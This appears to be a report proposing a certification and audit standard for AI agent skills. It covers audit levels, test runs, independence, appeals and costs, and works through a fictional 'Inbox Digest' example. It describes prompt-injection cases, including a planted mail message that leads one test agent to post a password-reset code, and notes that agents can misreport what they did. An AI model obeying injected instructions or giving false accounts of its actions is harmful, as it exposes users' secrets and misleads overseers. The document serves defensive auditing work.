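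ISO/IEC 17065, or ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), bars certifiers from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining the products they certify. ClawHub therefore couldn't certify the skills it distributes, and Chainguard couldn't certify the ones it rewrites. According to a checklist from HKCAS (2024), Hong Kong's accreditation scheme for certifiers, the people who review the test results and decide on certification must not have taken part in the testing. The certifier must also follow up on changes to the product, suspend or withdraw certificates when necessary, and handle appeals. ISO confirmed the standard in 2024 but has marked it for revision.

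Neither standard defines what makes a product acceptable. ISO/IEC 17065 leaves that to a "scheme", a set of rules for one kind of product. A scheme for skills would need at least the following.

| Part | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One digest for the folder, exact dependencies, and a list of linked pages | Inference from the fake Paperclip skills |
| Levels | Access sets the depth of the audit, and reach sets the order | Inference from Google's rules for apps |
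| Criteria | Separate findings for malice, carelessness and excess access | Inference, using dimensions from Koc and colleagues |
| Tests | Reading, code review, and repeated runs on several agents | Research on skills; the minimum numbers are an inference |
| Auditor | Tested competence, and no role in making or distributing the skill | ISO |
| Report | Method, findings, exclusions and expiry date | PJLabs and HKCAS; details of the agents are an inference |
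| New audit | Required after specified changes | ISO; the list of changes is an inference |
| Appeals | Decided by someone who took no part in the audit | HKCAS |

### The unit under audit

The auditor would examine one exact folder and record its digest, computed by a method the standard specifies. The folder must also list an exact version and digest for every dependency. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com and found that, of the 2,871 that declared a dependency, 2,830 (99%) had at least one without a fixed version. These skills would fail at first, but the fault is usually easy to correct.

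If a linked page contains instructions for the agent, the publisher should have to move them into the folder. If the page supplies changing data, such as a forecast, the auditor would list the address and exclude the data from the audit.

A remote MCP server has no folder to examine, so the auditor can only record its tool descriptions and test its behaviour. A pass for such a server should expire sooner, and the auditor shouldn't claim that it covers a fixed version.

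### Levels set by access and reach

The audit level should depend on what a skill can do, not on whether it looks hostile. Pandey and colleagues rated how much damage a skill's access could allow (its exposure) separately from malicious intent. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had no sign of malice, so an audit that checked only for malice would pass most of them.

| Level | Access | Minimum examination |
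|---|---|---|
| 1 | No private data, passwords, payments or commands, and the agent's software blocks them | Automated scan, and a person reads a random sample |
| 2 | Some of this access, but none of the Level 3 cases | One auditor reads every file and runs the skill |
| 3 | Passwords or payments, or private data together with text from strangers and a way to send data out | Two auditors, with runs on at least three agents |

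The last combination matters because a stranger could write text instructing the agent to send the private data elsewhere. Pandey and colleagues found it in 628 skills, about 10% of their sample, but observed no leaks through it.

The auditor has to set the level, because publishers' declarations are unreliable. Only 770 skills in the same sample listed any pre-approved tools, and only 166 of those lists matched what the skill could do.

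Auditors would examine the most widely installed skills first. Having few installations shouldn't lower the level of audit a skill receives, because it can still empty a bank account.

### Malice, carelessness and excess access

Koc and colleagues suggest that human reviewers record nine dimensions of a skill, such as where it sends data and how it handles passwords, instead of giving it a single label. A standard could then sort the findings into three kinds.

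- **Malice** is a harmful action or instruction that serves someone else at the user's expense and has no plausible honest purpose. The skill fails, and the auditor warns registries immediately.
- **Carelessness** is a fault that an outsider could exploit or that could cause harm by accident. A serious fault means failure, and the publisher gets a deadline for a minor one.
- **Excess access** is any access that the stated purpose doesn't require. The skill fails until the publisher removes the access or justifies it.

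A finding of malice needs the most proof because it is an accusation. Liu, Chen and colleagues called a skill malicious only if two researchers independently rated malice at least "probable". A standard could adopt the same rule for Level 3.

An audit standard should not count sensitive access alone against a skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports on two security specialists who labeled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. Under the labeling rules, they could not flag a skill just because it had sensitive access, and they could answer "insufficient evidence". An audit could call that result "incomplete", the term Adversa AI recommends for unfinished scans.

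These criteria don't cover expertise, so the report should either name a subject expert who checked the skill's method or state that nobody did.

### Reading, code review and test runs

The auditor reads all the prose and code, including files that no instruction mentions. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that changes the agent's permanent settings. Nothing else in the skill refers to the script, and the researchers' test runs never triggered it.

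Test runs find different problems than reading does. In the same study, reading flagged 2,631 skills for risky access and test runs flagged 1,686, but only 978 skills were flagged by both. The exact numbers are uncertain because a language model did the reading and most skills ran only once, but an audit that used only one method would probably miss many risky skills.

For the runs, a standard could combine rules from several research projects.

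1. The auditor sets up an isolated machine with fake mail, passwords and files, then gives the agent tasks chosen for that skill's abilities, as in *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026).
2. The agent does each task with the skill and again without it, from the same starting point. *SkillSentry* (2026) counts a harmful effect only if it actually happened, doesn't occur without the skill, and goes beyond what the skill declares.
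3. The machine records commands, network connections and file changes. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) keeps these records separate from the agent's own account, because an agent can report something that didn't happen.
4. The auditor applies rules written in advance to the records. Under the method in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), failing to reproduce a suspected attack does not count as evidence that the skill is harmless.

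The standard also has to specify how many runs are enough. If a skill causes harm in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 runs all look clean is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For 60 runs, it is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A decision rule could therefore require 60 clean runs per agent at Level 3, enough to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate for the tested tasks is below 5%. For a skill that makes payments, 300 clean runs would lower that limit to 1%.

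### Competence and independence

An accreditation body could test auditors by sending them all the same disguised set of harmful and harmless skills. Guo and colleagues have already built a suitable collection, but it is public, so the test would also need new samples that auditors couldn't recognise. The set must include harmless skills because an auditor who rejected every skill would otherwise get a perfect score.

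Level 3 requires work by more than one person. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, a lead reviewer rejected two plausible accusations. One concerned a supposed device fingerprint that was actually a random number generated on the user's machine.

ISO's independence rules would exclude publishers and distributors but would not remove every conflict of interest. They allow a certifier to own the scheme it certifies against, as AIUC does, though it must identify risks from its other business, such as selling insurance, and show how it reduces them. A skill standard should go further and forbid fees that depend on the result. It should also let the auditor choose what to examine, because CrossCert saved money by limiting its auditor's sample.

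ISO/IEC 17065 also requires a legally enforceable agreement with a client who is responsible for keeping the product compliant. Someone who publishes a free skill anonymously is unlikely to sign one. A company that depends on the skill could be the client instead, if it kept its own copy and could fix faults in it.

### Reports, new audits and appeals

The report would name the agents, their software versions and the models, with the date and number of runs for each. It would also list everything the auditor left out of the audit. A Level 3 pass might be valid for 90 days, and a Level 1 pass for a year.

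An old verdict should never apply to a copy with a new digest, but the new copy may not need a full audit. If the only change is a spelling correction, the auditor can compare the versions and issue a new statement. The auditor would have to repeat the relevant tests if the extension had a new web address, permission, dependency or owner, or after a newly discovered attack or a major change to an agent named in the report.

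A publisher who disputes a finding would appeal to the certifier. According to HKCAS, ISO/IEC 17065 requires the appeal to be decided by someone who didn't work on the audit and hasn't worked for or advised the publisher in the past two years. A warning about malicious behavior should stay in place during the appeal, because removing it could expose more users. Users should be able to challenge a pass in the same way.

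### A worked audit: Inbox Digest

Inbox Digest is an invented skill that has an agent summarise unread mail each morning and post the summary to a chat channel. Koc and colleagues give a similar skill as an example of legitimate data transfer, because the user chooses the channel. The publisher declares that the skill:

- reads mail but doesn't send or delete it;
- runs one Python script;
- contacts one address, chat.example;
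- uses one access key, for the chat service;
- writes no files.

The skill is in Level 3 because it reads private mail, anyone can send the user a message, and the agent can post outside the mailbox. Two auditors test it on three agents, each with 60 runs with the skill and 60 without. Without the skill, the agent has the same mail and chat access and a one-sentence description of the task. One message in the fake mailbox contains a request for the reader to post a password-reset code to the channel.

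The table uses the nine dimensions from Koc and colleagues.

| Dimension | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Reading | Clear and accurate |
| Behaviour | Runs | Agents A and B post only summaries; agent C also posts the reset code in 9 of 60 runs, but in none without the skill |
| Privilege and exposure | Comparison with the declaration | Level 3; the script also writes a file, which the publisher didn't declare |
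| Where data goes | Network records | Only to chat.example |
| Handling of secrets | Code review | The script uses the chat key but doesn't store it |
| Persistence | File records | A log containing mail text stays on the computer |
| Hidden instructions | Reading | None, but one visible sentence tells the agent to carry out quick requests in the mail |
| Bundled code | Code review | One dependency has no fixed version |
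| Interaction between tools | Runs | A stranger's message can reach the channel through the mail and chat tools |

The sentence about quick requests probably explains agent C's behaviour. If the skill made no difference, a split as uneven as 9 to 0 would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The auditors find no malice, but they fail the skill for serious carelessness and undeclared file access.

The publisher deletes the sentence and the log, and pins the dependency's version. The auditors check the changes and repeat the runs, and none of the agents posts the code. A person at the certifier who took no part in the tests then approves this statement.

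| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Inbox Digest 1.0, with the digest of the corrected folder |
| Standard | Version 1 of the skill standard, Level 3 |
| Result | No malice found; carelessness: pass; excess access: pass |
| Condition | Use only with a private channel |
| Tested with | Agents A, B and C, with software versions, model names and dates; 60 clean runs each |
| Not tested | Other agents, other skills loaded at the same time, and the chat service |
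| Dates | Issued 1 March, expires 30 May |
| Signature | The certifier's, with the names of the auditors and the decision-maker and a digest of the full report |

In April the publisher releases version 1.1, which also contacts stats.example to count users.

1. The new folder has a different digest, so the user's software finds no statement for it and keeps running version 1.0.
2. The auditors compare the versions and find changes only in the script and the declared permissions. The new address requires another code review and new runs.
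3. The network records show that the script sends the number of messages and the user's email address to stats.example.
4. Version 1.1 fails for excess access, because counting users doesn't require their email addresses. Version 1.0 keeps its pass.
5. The publisher appeals, arguing that the address prevents double counting. A new reviewer rejects the appeal because a random number created at installation would do the same job. The publisher makes that change in version 1.2, which passes after another partial audit.

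### What the audits would cost

Auditing a million skills for four hours each would take 4 million hours. That is a year's work for about 2,200 auditors, each working 1,800 hours.

Four hours is too long for many skills. According to *SkillsBench* (2026), the median SKILL.md file is 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 800 words, and 60% of skills consist of that file alone. A person could read a file of that length in minutes. A Level 3 audit by two people, however, might take more than four hours.

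Levels reduce total auditor time far more than faster reading would. If the exposure ratings from Pandey and colleagues applied to all million skills and stood in for audit levels, the 58% with low exposure would be Level 1 and take no auditor time. The 16% with medium exposure would be Level 2 and take one hour each, and the 26% with high or critical exposure would be Level 3 and take four hours each. Unit 42 recommends security review for a similar share of ClawHub, 21.8%.

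Accounting for reach reduces it further. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 1% of ClawHub's skills had 21% of all downloads in June, and the top 10% had 47%. The table assumes the same distribution of downloads across a million skills.

| Skills covered | Skills people audit | Auditor-years | Share of downloads covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, four hours each | 1,000,000 | 2,222 | 100% |
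| All, by level | 420,000 | 662 | 100% |
| Top 10%, four hours each | 100,000 | 222 | 47% |
| Top 10%, by level | 42,000 | 66 | 47% |
| Top 1%, four hours each | 10,000 | 22 | 21% |

In the rows that use levels, the coverage includes Level 1 skills that get only an automated scan. Reading a random sample of those skills would add some time.

The estimate of 66 auditor-years is probably low. Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular skills, and exposure rose with popularity among the rest. At least 1,250 of the skills they scored at zero still had some sensitive ability. Moving that share of the top 10% to Level 2 would add 11 auditor-years. Their ratings also come from their own company's scanner, which no outsider has evaluated.

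Updates could take more auditor time than the first audits. If each of the 42,000 skills changed four times a year and each change took an hour to check, that would add 93 auditor-years of work each year. Eight laboratories doing ten audits a week each would take ten years to finish the first round alone. Skills outside the programme would still account for the other 53% of downloads.

### What a standard can't yet settle

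The same skill can be harmless with one model and harmful with another. *SkillGuard* (2026) tested three agents against attacks hidden in skills and found that the results depended on both the model and the software around it. Some attacks on Claude Code failed because the agent struggled with the task, not because it recognised the danger, so a better model might complete them. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 tended to read a skill and then skip some of its steps, so a test could also miss a harmful instruction in a skipped step.

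A report should therefore give each agent's result separately and never average them, because safe results with two agents don't protect users of a third. It should also record whether each agent completed the skill's normal task. If it didn't, the result is "incomplete", even if nothing bad happened.

There isn't enough evidence to say how many agents an audit should test. *SkillAudit* (2026) measured the usefulness of 226 skills on six combinations of agent and model, but ran its safety tests on only three. Testing every combination is impossible with more than 70 platforms, so a pass should apply only to the combinations named in the audit report.

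The model behind a given name may change. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) lists the model names it sent to online services, but notes that these names don't show exactly which model answered. An auditor has the same problem unless the provider offers a fixed, verifiable version. The audit report should give the test dates, and the auditor could repeat a few tests each month to detect changes.

Automated reviewers are also inconsistent. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) ran several scanners three times on the same skills. Overall accuracy barely changed, but SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, both used by ClawHub, often changed their verdicts on individual skills. The scanner Pandey and colleagues used gave the same verdict in 84% of 89 repeat scans. An audit report should show how often a scanner's verdict changed, and a person should resolve the disagreements.

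*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It ran 60 attack cases three times, and in 27 of 30 categories the number of successful attacks varied by no more than one between runs. But each category had only two cases on average, so the number had little room to vary. Someone installing a single skill also needs stable totals less than a stable result for that skill.

Skills can also be safe separately but dangerous together, for example when one reads private files and another posts to a website. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined this risk by comparing the abilities of 1,520 ClawHub skills in pairs. Those skills form about 1.15 million pairs, and a million skills would form about 500 billion. Auditors can't test every pair, so an audit report should list the skill's abilities in a standard form. A user's software could then warn them about a dangerous combination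 when they install a second skill.
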